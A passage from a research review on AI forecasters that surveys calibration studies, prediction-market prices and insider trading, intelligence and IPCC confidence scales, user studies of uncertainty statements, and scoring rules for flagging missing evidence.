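Both tests therefore concern future events or disputed facts, not facts that someone is keeping private. CruxBench instructs models to ask about events that will occur within the window. Many disagreements in the basketball forecasts were about public facts, such as the 23 turnovers, which anyone could check in the record of the earlier game. A forecaster whose crux is a public fact should search again before telling the user that evidence is missing.

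## Live forecasting records, markets and private information

Experiments can add a fact to a forecaster's inputs or remove one, but only forecasts of real events show how often AI forecasters are overconfident in practice and how much they would have benefited from better evidence. Prediction markets are a useful comparison because a price far from a forecast may mean that traders have evidence the forecaster lacks.

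### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Studies of real questions differ even on whether models are overconfident or underconfident. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models the text of 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and the models had no news or search. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 9 to 16 points for the other four. Only Claude had a better Brier score than always forecasting 40%, the share of questions that resolved to Yes.

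The study's headline figures look much worse than this, with expected calibration error ranging from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. But the prompt asked for a yes or no answer and then for the confidence "that the answer is 'yes'", which is easy to misread. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had picked. Nel's scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident forecast of Yes. When GPT-5.2 gave 90% or more, the event happened 34% of the time, but its own answer was right about 72% of the time. If its numbers are read as confidence in its own answer, it was overconfident by about 24 points rather than 62. Three other models show a milder version of the same mismatch and Claude shows almost none, so the headline figures exaggerate Claude's lead.

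Models that can search tend to err the other way. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 matches about a day before kickoff. All four were underconfident, meaning that the results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.068 to 0.116. Some of this was luck, because favourites did unusually well. Sides that the betting odds gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, so the odds looked underconfident too.

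*AIA Forecaster* also reports that language models hedge towards 50%. Its final correction multiplies the log-odds of a forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. On questions from ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. It would have worsened the score of an overconfident forecaster. Fitting the same type of correction to bots' forecasts in Metaculus tournaments from early 2025 improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. These corrections leave a forecast of 50% unchanged, so they don't help distinguish an outcome that depends on chance from one already settled by evidence the forecaster can't see.

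The most favourable results come from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live prediction markets. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found small calibration errors for many models across 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025. But they gave the models current market prices along with the news, and a model that stays close to a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated itself.

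Access to evidence and prices probably explains much of the disagreement, since Nel's models had neither. The choice of questions also matters. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions, also without search. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score ranged from 0.126 on weather to 0.195 on sport, while the average scores of four Claude models differed by at most 0.009. Newer models may also be better calibrated, but we can't tell from these studies because the questions and evidence changed along with the models.

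### Good calibration without the decisive evidence

The outsider's 50% forecasts were equally well calibrated for the coins and the sealed letters, although decisive evidence was missing only for the letters. Forecasts of real events can show a similar pattern. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded the results from four commercial search services for 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions every two days, starting on September 14, 2026. Once most of the questions had settled, they removed anything that showed the market's price and gave the stored results to four models released before the recording began. On match winners and other standard sports bets, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Nearly all of the gap between the models and the market came from other questions, such as those about album sales, review scores and awards.

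The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price and spread out about as widely, but it had only about half the resolution. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event differs between questions with high forecasts and questions with low ones. In the standard split,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variance of the outcomes

where the calibration error is a mean squared gap. The market was therefore better at telling which events would happen.

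Two perfectly calibrated forecasters with equally spread forecasts would have equal resolution, so neither the models nor the market can have been perfectly calibrated. Their errors could have been the same size but in opposite directions, with the models' forecasts slightly too extreme and the market's not quite extreme enough. Low resolution doesn't prove that evidence was missing, because a forecaster that misread its evidence would also have low resolution.

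### How much the inputs limit a forecast

Because the search results were fixed, Tao and colleagues could change the model and the search service separately. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for the last forecast before each event.

| Forecaster | Search service | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Serper | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tavily | 0.218 |
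| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Exa | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Parallel | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Tavily | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tavily | 0.220 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Tavily | 0.217 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Tavily | 0.208 |
| Market price | Not applicable | 0.176 |

Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four original models differed by 0.027 on the same evidence. Most of the 0.043 came from Serper, which returned the smallest share of relevant results. The other three services were within 0.006 of each other, even though about four in five web addresses appeared in just one service's results. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the test period, did not score significantly better than the best three of the original models.

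All the models trailed the market, and their scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models took in information more slowly than markets near the end. This may be because much of the late evidence reached traders through channels that a news search does not cover.

To find out why the models fell behind, Tao and colleagues examined 111 cases, from 49 questions, in which the models' Brier score was more than 0.1 worse than the market's. An AI judge, told the outcome, looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and could have been known in time. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not received as to misreading. Often another search service had returned the missing fact, or nobody had searched for it. In other cases the fact was in sales-tracking data, streaming counts or dashboards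 that search engines don't index. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the judge was itself Gemini 3.8 Flash and a fact can look more decisive to someone who already knows the answer.

These causes call for different responses. If another search service has the fact, the forecaster should search again. If the fact is in a sales database that the forecaster can't open, the forecaster should flag this and name the database. The judge's last category, "unknowable", covered cases where nothing public pointed to the outcome and the market was also unsure. Those outcomes may have depended on chance or on well-kept secrets.

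Tests on past events can hide a forecaster's lack of decisive evidence, because its search results may include information from after the event. Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches after 60 of the questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages. One service's results still all but revealed the outcome of 92% of those questions. With those results, Gemini's Brier score was 0.080, far better than the market's.

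### What a price can reveal

For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. Traders still put the chance of passing 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. A forecaster that compared the projections with the market price would have had good reason to suspect that traders had better sales data, even without seeing it, and could have flagged that suspicion.

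But a large gap between forecast and price can arise in other ways. Another question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Every model read about the limits, yet three forecast a chance between 43% and 60%, while the market price implied 6%. Traders didn't need private evidence to reach that price; they only had to interpret the public information better. In a third case, the models quickly raised their forecasts after a new release's average review score passed 90 on a public website, while the market stayed below 50% on a question that resolved to Yes.

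Even so, a model's disagreement with the market is a useful warning on average. Tao and colleagues simulated a trader who bought whichever side a model favoured whenever its forecast was more than five points from the price. When the trader sold at the next recording, the loss was between 11 and 14 cents per dollar across the four models. Trading costs account for some of this, but prices also tended to move further from the model's forecast.

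How far a forecaster should follow a price depends on why prices usually move. Suppose the price of a contract on the drug in Question B jumps from 50% to 80% without any news. If 80% of such jumps in a busy market come from leaks and the rest are noise, the outsider should raise its forecast to 86% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). If only 30% come from leaks, as might happen in a market where one large order can move the price, it should raise its forecast to about 64%. In both cases, the forecaster should also flag the possible leak.

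Noise in market prices can also last for weeks. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets. The effect was still present after 60 days. A strange price that has lasted for weeks therefore does not necessarily reflect good information.

A market price can match the forecast even when decisive information is hidden. If everyone who has read the regulator's letter obeys the rules against trading on it, the price will stay near 50%, as it would for the coin. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the forecaster saw the price first. In the World Cup study, each model's probability that the first-named team would win correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the probability implied by betting odds. The agents disagreed about the most likely result in only eight matches, all close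 to even. Ding and colleagues conclude that the disagreements came from weak evidence, not from one agent finding private information.

A forecaster should therefore make its own forecast before looking at the market price, so that it can measure the gap between them. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price, that gap shrank by about half. Gemini's Brier score improved by 0.018, which is a good reason to use the price in the final forecast. But a user who received only the final forecast couldn't tell how far the original one was from the price.

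### Combining forecasts with prices

A less accurate forecast can still improve a price. If g is the price and f is the model's forecast, the combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ is the weight on the model. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that the weight with the lowest expected Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. What matters is whether the model tends to disagree with the price in the direction of the price's errors. For example, suppose the price is 50% on 100 questions, the model says 70% on all of them, and 55 of the events happen. The model's Brier score is 0.27, worse than the price's 0.25. But the best weight is 0.25, which gives a combined forecast of 55% and a score of 0.2475.

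*AIA Forecaster* estimated such weights on two sets of questions. One set had 322 questions from heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, each with forecasts at five dates. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111. The best combination scored 0.106, with 33% of the weight on the system (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%) and 67% on the market price. At those weights, a forecast of 40% and a price of 70% would combine to about 60%.

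On the other set, 76 ForecastBench questions taken from public prediction markets, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The system received 87% of the weight in the combined forecast, and adding the market price did not improve its score. A weight that suits one market can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Tao and colleagues found no such benefit. Giving their models 20% of the weight produced a score of 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. Their markets were mainly about sport, and their models did not choose their own searches. The researchers instead replayed evidence from before the outcome. The AIA system searched for news about events that had already happened, so leaked outcomes could have inflated its weight. Its developers estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained later information, and their checks on ForecastBench suggested that this made little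 difference. They also tested the system on 64 live markets, where such leaks are impossible. It scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which was better.

Trading volume may explain some of the variation. Tiwari and colleagues combined the forecasts of four open-weight models, which saw only the question, with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Across 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, yet the combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. For markets and crowds, the models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Models seem to add less to a price set by many traders. In a later set of 1,173 questions, the combination's improvement was inconclusive.

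Averaging the model's forecast with the market price can cancel some of their errors, even if both rest on the same facts. The weights of one-third on the model and two-thirds on the price therefore don't measure how much useful evidence the price lacked or how much private information traders had.

The models' stated confidence also did no better than chance when Tiwari and colleagues used it to predict whether a model would beat the outside forecast on a given question. A measure based on past results did better, ranking a win above a loss about 68% of the time. Users are therefore better off checking where a forecaster has been right when it disagreed with the market.

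### Trading before the news

Some traders do have decisive private information, or something close to it. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six newly created Polymarket accounts that bet on an attack on Iran in the hours before the American and Israeli strike of February 2026. They paid as little as ten cents for contracts that would pay a dollar, and together made about $1.2 million. Bets on Taylor Swift's engagement and several OpenAI product launches have also raised suspicions of insider trading. Mitts and Ofir, whose work the paper summarises, estimate that suspicious traders made about $143 million on Polymarket over two years. Their method selects trades partly for being profitable, so a few of these traders could just have been lucky.

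The Iran bets show that a market price may reveal little private information in time to help a forecaster. An AI that checked the market while contracts still cost ten cents would have seen a 10% chance of an attack and no obvious sign that anyone knew better.

Nechepurenko tried to measure such leaks from prices, using a score equal to the share of a price's total move that happens before the first public news. If a price opens at 20%, reaches 60% just before the news and ends at 100%, the score is 0.5. In a pilot on 725 markets with approximate news times, the scores did not distinguish markets settled by news events from a matched comparison group. They also changed when Nechepurenko shifted the assumed time of the news. Nechepurenko concludes that detecting informed trading also requires data about the accounts, such as their age and how they were funded.

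A forecaster can do better by asking who would learn the answer early. Nechepurenko restricts the search for informed trading to military action, unpublished company information and regulatory decisions, where a few people make the decision or learn the outcome before everyone else. On such questions, a forecaster may be justified in flagging missing evidence even if the price looks normal. An unusual price, or a burst of trading by new accounts, would strengthen the case for a flag.

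### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In 1980, the economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued that a price cannot reveal all information if the information is costly to obtain. Suppose a trader could find out how the regulator's committee voted by spending $10,000 on an investigation. If the price moved to 95% the instant the trader had the answer, they could not profit from it and would not pay for the investigation. If nobody paid, the price would stay at 50%. A trader will investigate only if the price stays wrong long enough for them to earn back the $10,000. Nechepurenko notes that some mispricing must therefore persist.

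The argument does not cover a member of the committee, who doesn't have to pay to learn the vote. Laws, contracts or fear of being caught may still keep that person from trading, and then the price contains none of the information.

Market prices can leave out private information even when everyone who has it trades. Galanis gave AI agents private signals and had them trade in markets of three. The combined signals always settled the question. In theory, rational traders should work out each other's signals from the trades until the price reaches the right answer. The test had four levels of difficulty, based on how much the traders had to reason about what the others knew.

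Across 1,772 markets, the median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the third and 0.5 at the hardest. Letting the agents post comments or trade for longer did not help. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the first three levels but not at the hardest, where fewer markets ended with a high price on the wrong outcome and more ended near 0.5. To an observer, the two outcomes in those markets would have looked equally likely, even though the three traders together had enough information to determine the correct one.

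Human traders have similar trouble. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Real markets differ from these experiments, and a trader who had the regulator's letter would not need to infer anything from other people's trades. The results matter more for questions where the evidence is spread among many people, such as whether a large construction project will finish on time.

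### When better forecasts make prices less revealing

AI trading could make prices reflect less private evidence. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, argued in November that an investor with a better forecast from public data has less reason to act on a private clue. For example, an investor might visit a supplier and find unexpectedly strong orders. If an AI has already inferred most of the company's sales from published reports, the visit changes the investor's forecast less. The investor then trades less on what they saw, so the price reflects less of it.

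In Shimao's model, an investor's position responds to a private clue by β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes the expected payoff, γ is the investor's risk aversion and v is the payoff's remaining variance. Better public analysis lowers β, but it also lowers v, which encourages larger bets. Suppose the public data leave a variance of 100 in the company's underlying value, the clue's error also has a variance of 100, and chance adds a variance of 50 to the payoff. Then β is 1/2 and v is 100. If better AI cuts the variance in underlying value to 50, β falls to 1/3 and v to about 83. The position then responds 20% less to the clue, even though the remaining risk is lower.

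Shimao calculates how clearly prices would distinguish private news from unrelated trading in a simulated market. The measure falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first use it, and to 2.07 after they retrain their systems on the new prices, a drop of about 16% in total. Less capable observers, however, learn more from prices, because prices also reflect some of the AI's analysis of public data. In another simulation, prices give such observers about 36% more information as advanced AI spreads, while the information prices add to the best public analysis falls by about 13%.

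The evidence from outside the simulations is indirect. In American company data, adding current market information reduced a simple model's error in forecasting earnings by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. Shimao also gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial records and a hypothetical private estimate of a company's next earnings. With past share returns included, the newer model responded about 6% less to the private estimate. Both results fit the argument, but neither shows that actual market prices now contain less private information.

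If Shimao is right, the AI forecasters that read public evidence best gain the least from market prices, and they should be careful about treating a matching price as confirmation. When most traders use similar systems to read the same reports, the market price will tend to be close to the forecaster's number, whether or not the regulator has already made a decision it hasn't announced.

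## Studies of people: stating and using evidence gaps

People seldom notice on their own that a forecast is missing decisive evidence. For example, a forecast and a market price can agree while the regulator's decision is in a sealed letter, so a user will often learn about the letter only if someone mentions it.

### Judging with half the arguments

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States to advise a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments, with 503 people reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate.

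People who read half the arguments rated their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in how they rated their information was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022. But their recommendations depended heavily on which arguments they read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the case against. The one-sided groups were also more confident in their advice, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

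Some of this is unsurprising, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge. Participants could not know what the researchers had withheld and had little reason to care about an imaginary school. A one-sided article is itself a clue that something is missing, but nothing in the ratings suggests that readers noticed it.

The researchers then showed the remaining arguments to half of the readers who had seen only one side, expecting them to keep their first opinion. About two-thirds did, but enough switched that 52% of these readers favoured a merger, close to the control group's 55%. People can apparently use missing evidence once they have it. The experiment did not test the effect of telling people about a gap without filling it. According to *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance?*, several models of information seeking predict that people who notice a gap will search more actively.

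Experienced professionals can still misjudge how much they know. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners and found that the officials tended to be overconfident (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025, as described in The Japan Times, 2025).

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

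Some professions require forecasters to describe their evidence separately from their probability. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It defines seven bands of likelihood, with "roughly even chance" covering 45% to 55%. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, such as the amount and quality of the source material. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts should also note gaps in their knowledge and, where appropriate, say what developments would change their judgment.

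For the drug in Question B, an analyst might write: "There is a roughly even chance that the regulator will announce approval. We have high confidence in this judgment. The committee may already have voted, and we have not seen the result." Only the last sentence is a missing-evidence flag. Confidence could be high for both the drug and the coin, because the public file on the drug might be extensive and reliable.

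The confidence scale has not worked well in practice. NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper with information up to April 2019, reports that agencies defined the levels differently and that senior readers found them confusing. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper's example of nonsense is a low-confidence forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another.

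A real briefing came close to that combination and made sense. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) describe how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a reactor in Syria. Hayden was all but certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment low confidence because analysts had found no other part of such a programme. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy required an imminent threat and the low confidence made a strike hard to justify. Hayden based his certainty on general reasoning about what the reactor could be for, and by stating low confidence he told Bush that direct evidence was missing.

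Climate scientists similarly separate confidence from likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) base confidence on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Likelihood is a probability, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. They say report authors should not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge, so a scientist who has no idea whether a region's rainfall will rise or fall has to describe the state of the evidence instead. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* notes that the IPCC has made such a framework its standard.

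This rule keeps readers from mistaking an uninformed 50% for an informed one, but it would not reveal the sealed letter. The guidance also advises authors to consider assessing two findings separately when one depends on the other. This would help more, since the forecaster would give the chance that the committee has voted yes, and then the chance that the drug is approved if it has.

### Do decision makers wait for more information?

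Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the extent of reasonable disagreement, and how far new information could change the estimate. The third is close to resilience. They tested all three on 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College, using hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist plot.

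In the rescue scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. The text also described each part of their confidence in a few words, which the researchers varied at random. For example, the analysts either did or did not believe that further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that decision makers should gather more information first. The table shows the average ratings across the three scenarios.

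| | Analysts disagree | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| New information could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| New information is unlikely to change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

The prospect of useful information raised the rating by 0.88 points when the analysts mostly agreed. When they disagreed, it made a difference of only 0.31 points, which could be chance. The officials therefore used the statement without any training in what it meant. The statement affected their willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected their other answers, such as whether they supported the operation.

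They also leaned towards waiting when there was little to gain. The lowest average rating, 4.31, was still above the midpoint of the scale, and disagreement among analysts raised it to 5.01 even though further work was unlikely to help. A company that pays for every delay could lose money this way. Because the decisions were imaginary, we cannot tell from the ratings whether anyone made better decisions.

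The search for Osama bin Laden shows how a statement about missing evidence can matter in a real decision. In autumn 2010, officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011, they had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and Obama ordered the raid, although two senior CIA officials had put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed. An AI forecaster should likewise update its statement about missing evidence if that evidence can no longer be obtained in time.

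In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each of the three parts of their confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. For instance, they thought further study was especially unlikely to change their answer on whether Congress would pass gun control legislation that year. So people with no special training can distinguish between lacking evidence and expecting to learn more, though the experiment did not test whether their ratings were accurate.

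### Telling users what an algorithm cannot see

Friedman and Zeckhauser's participants read about other people's evidence. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) instead gave people facts that an algorithm lacked and studied how they used them. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a price from a statistical model that used only five of them, without the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials or the type of heating.

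One group received no warning about this. A second read a list of the three missing facts at the start. A third read the same list at the start and again beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted. Everyone learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, and the researchers measured accuracy on the other 12.

On average, participants came about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model did. Their advantage was about $17,500 with no warning, $15,600 with one warning and $20,200 with repeated warnings, but neither kind of warning changed accuracy significantly overall. Among people with less experience browsing homes for sale, the single warning slightly increased errors, though this effect was barely statistically significant.

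The repeated warnings did change how people worked. Experienced participants in the other groups often relied on their own judgment of the house, while those who got repeated warnings combined the model's price with the facts it lacked. One described assuming the model had used average values for those facts, then adjusting its price up or down.

With only eight facts on the screen and immediate feedback, people in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the quality rating, so the warnings may have had little to add. Holstein and colleagues suggest that warnings could help more when users face hundreds of facts or never learn the outcome. But their participants could see everything the model was missing. A user who hears about the regulator's letter still doesn't know what is in it, and has to decide whether to wait, ask or act.

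### Uncertainty statements from language models

Stating uncertainty can easily change how often users accept a language model's answers, but it often fails to improve their judgment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also reviews an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which users followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A missing-evidence flag may also fail to improve judgment if the user has no better access to the evidence than the forecaster.

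The form of the statement also affects whether people check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared uncertainty shown for individual words or word fragments, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links, run fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. These results suggest that flags for missing evidence may not help people check answers, although the markings showed only the model's confidence, not what to look for.

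Admitting uncertainty can make a system seem more trustworthy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment in which medium levels of stated uncertainty increased trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A forecaster that mentions a regulator's letter might therefore sound well informed even if no letter exists.

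### General hedges and named gaps

A general hedge, such as "this forecast is uncertain", could apply equally to the coin and the drug. Naming the gap should be more useful, but there is little evidence for this. In the closest test, Duke's *Probability and confidence* (2023), participants read analysts' judgments about overseas military operations, estimated probabilities, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Numerical ranges helped them understand probability phrases but not confidence levels, which they did not properly account for in their estimates or decisions. In an experiment with 510 people, participants' approval matched the stated confidence more closely when they were told where the analyst's uncertainty came from.

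Duke's results are consistent with Friedman and Zeckhauser's. Participants misread abstract labels such as "low confidence", but officials responded sensibly to a plain statement that further investigation could change the estimate. Neither study measured whether people then found the missing evidence.

Explanations don't always have an effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and the groups reported similar reliance on the AI. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, so an explanation may add little when they already understand the signal it accompanies.

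Both warnings in Holstein and colleagues' study named the same three facts, which only one group kept seeing, so the results are not evidence for specific warnings over general ones. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, reviewed 413 experiments and found that deep uncertainty, which probabilities cannot fully describe, is underrepresented in them.

No published experiment appears to have given users the same forecast with no comment, a general hedge or a statement of what evidence is missing, and then let them seek that evidence. The two visa lotteries described earlier would suit this test, with users rather than the forecaster paying to see the organisers' records. A good statement of the missing evidence would increase purchases of the records for the completed draw and leave them unchanged for the pending one.

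### Will users ignore frequent flags?

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In Holstein and colleagues' study, the group that saw a warning beside every house did at least as well as the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But those warnings were always true, the missing facts were on the screen and the task took a single session. The study doesn't show how someone would respond after months of warnings that turned up nothing useful.

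The intelligence agencies' habit of writing "moderate" is a real case of a label so common that it tells readers almost nothing.

False flags can also make users miss real evidence. In the earlier example of 100 questions and ten letters, one forecaster flagged eight letters and nine other questions. Suppose a second forecaster flags all ten letters and 30 other questions, and that users follow up flags only as often as past flags have proved correct. They would follow up 47% of the first forecaster's flags and 25% of the second's. On average, they would read 3.8 letters with the first forecaster and 2.5 with the second. Real users may not adjust in this way, but if they do, a forecaster has to be selective even when each enquiry takes little effort.

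### Could a flag become an excuse?

A forecaster could blame a poor forecast on evidence it could not see. ODNI addresses a similar problem by telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. A forecaster that flags missing evidence is easier to hold to account than one that abstains, because its probability can still be compared with the outcome. Users might still forgive a bad forecast more readily if it came with a flag, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

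Users may also want an excuse to delay. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that decision makers sometimes act with exaggerated hesitancy to avoid responsibility. The officials at the National War College tended to favour delay even when further work was unlikely to help much, although the study does not show why. *Communicating Uncertainty* also argues that experts should tell decision makers candidly what they do and do not know, but that if experts are too hesitant, overstated claims may displace their knowledge. A forecaster should therefore give its number first and keep any note about missing evidence short.

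### Will users override good forecasts?

Some users treat missing information as a reason to dismiss a forecast. One experienced participant who saw Holstein and colleagues' single warning wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because the model lacked information. The increase in errors among less experienced people may have had the same cause. People often override an algorithm without good reason, as the broken-leg example and the study of bail judges showed.

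However, participants in all three groups beat the model on average, so banning adjustments would have made the predictions worse. They had facts that the model lacked, and most could learn from feedback how much those facts mattered. A user who knows only that a letter exists has no comparable basis for changing the forecast. If that user pessimistically lowers the outsider's 50% to 30%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29.

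Users can also count the same evidence twice. Heating type predicted house prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 points because the other facts already contained most of the same information. Holstein and colleagues saw no double counting in their experiment but warn that it could happen elsewhere. For example, a user might raise the forecast after calling an industry analyst who is optimistic about the drug, without realising that the analyst had read the same public file as the forecaster.

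A flag could be worded to discourage such mistakes: "The regulator has probably decided. The 50% forecast already allows for either decision, so there is no reason to change it unless you learn something that is not in the public file." No published experiment appears to have tested whether users would follow this advice.

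## Training and scoring forecasters to report missing evidence

Developers often train AI forecasters on past questions, using a proper scoring rule to reward each forecast. This teaches a forecaster to give better probabilities but not to explain why it is uncertain. Suppose a model makes two attempts at Question B, about the drug, and answers 50% both times but mentions the regulator's letter in only one of them. Both attempts get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the regulator announces, so training favours neither. The score also would not penalise the model for wrongly saying that decisive evidence about the coin was missing.

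In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) told a model to acknowledge when its context was insufficient and widen its uncertainty. But the reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, so leaving out the acknowledgement did not lower it.

### What a single outcome can reward

One possible fix is to ask for a second-order forecast, which spreads weight over several probabilities instead of giving one. An honest forecaster would put half the weight on 95% and half on 5% for the drug, but all of it on 50% for the coin. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any penalty based on the outcome could be designed so that forecasters do best by reporting these weights honestly. They conclude that there seems to be no counterpart to the strictly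 proper scoring rules that work for ordinary probabilities.

The penalty can depend only on the report and the outcome. In the letter and coin examples, approval and heads are equally likely, so any given report has the same expected penalty on both questions. If "half on 95%, half on 5%" is the best report for the drug, it is also the best report for the coin, where it is false. The formal theorem in Bengs and colleagues' paper covers two broad types of penalty, one that pushes forecasters towards distributions that are too narrow and one that pushes them towards distributions that are too flat. The argument from equal expected penalties is not limited to those two types.

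*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, notes that most methods have settings that directly change how much uncertainty they report, so the amount is largely arbitrary. A fixed bonus or penalty for flags would have the same problem. If the model gained 0.05 points for every flag, it would flag everything, and if it lost 0.05 points, it would flag nothing.

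Single outcomes still allow a partial check. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes checking whether, among forecasts with the same reported distribution, the event happens as often as the distribution's average implies. This would catch a forecaster whose flagged 50% forecasts came true 65% of the time. But it would miss one that flagged all the coins and none of the drugs, because both groups of forecasts would still come true about half the time.

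### Predicting two answers instead of one

Bengs and colleagues think the problem arises because the penalty compares a distribution over probabilities directly with an outcome, rather than with the probability of that outcome. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by collecting two independent answers to each question. It compares the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know what there is to know.

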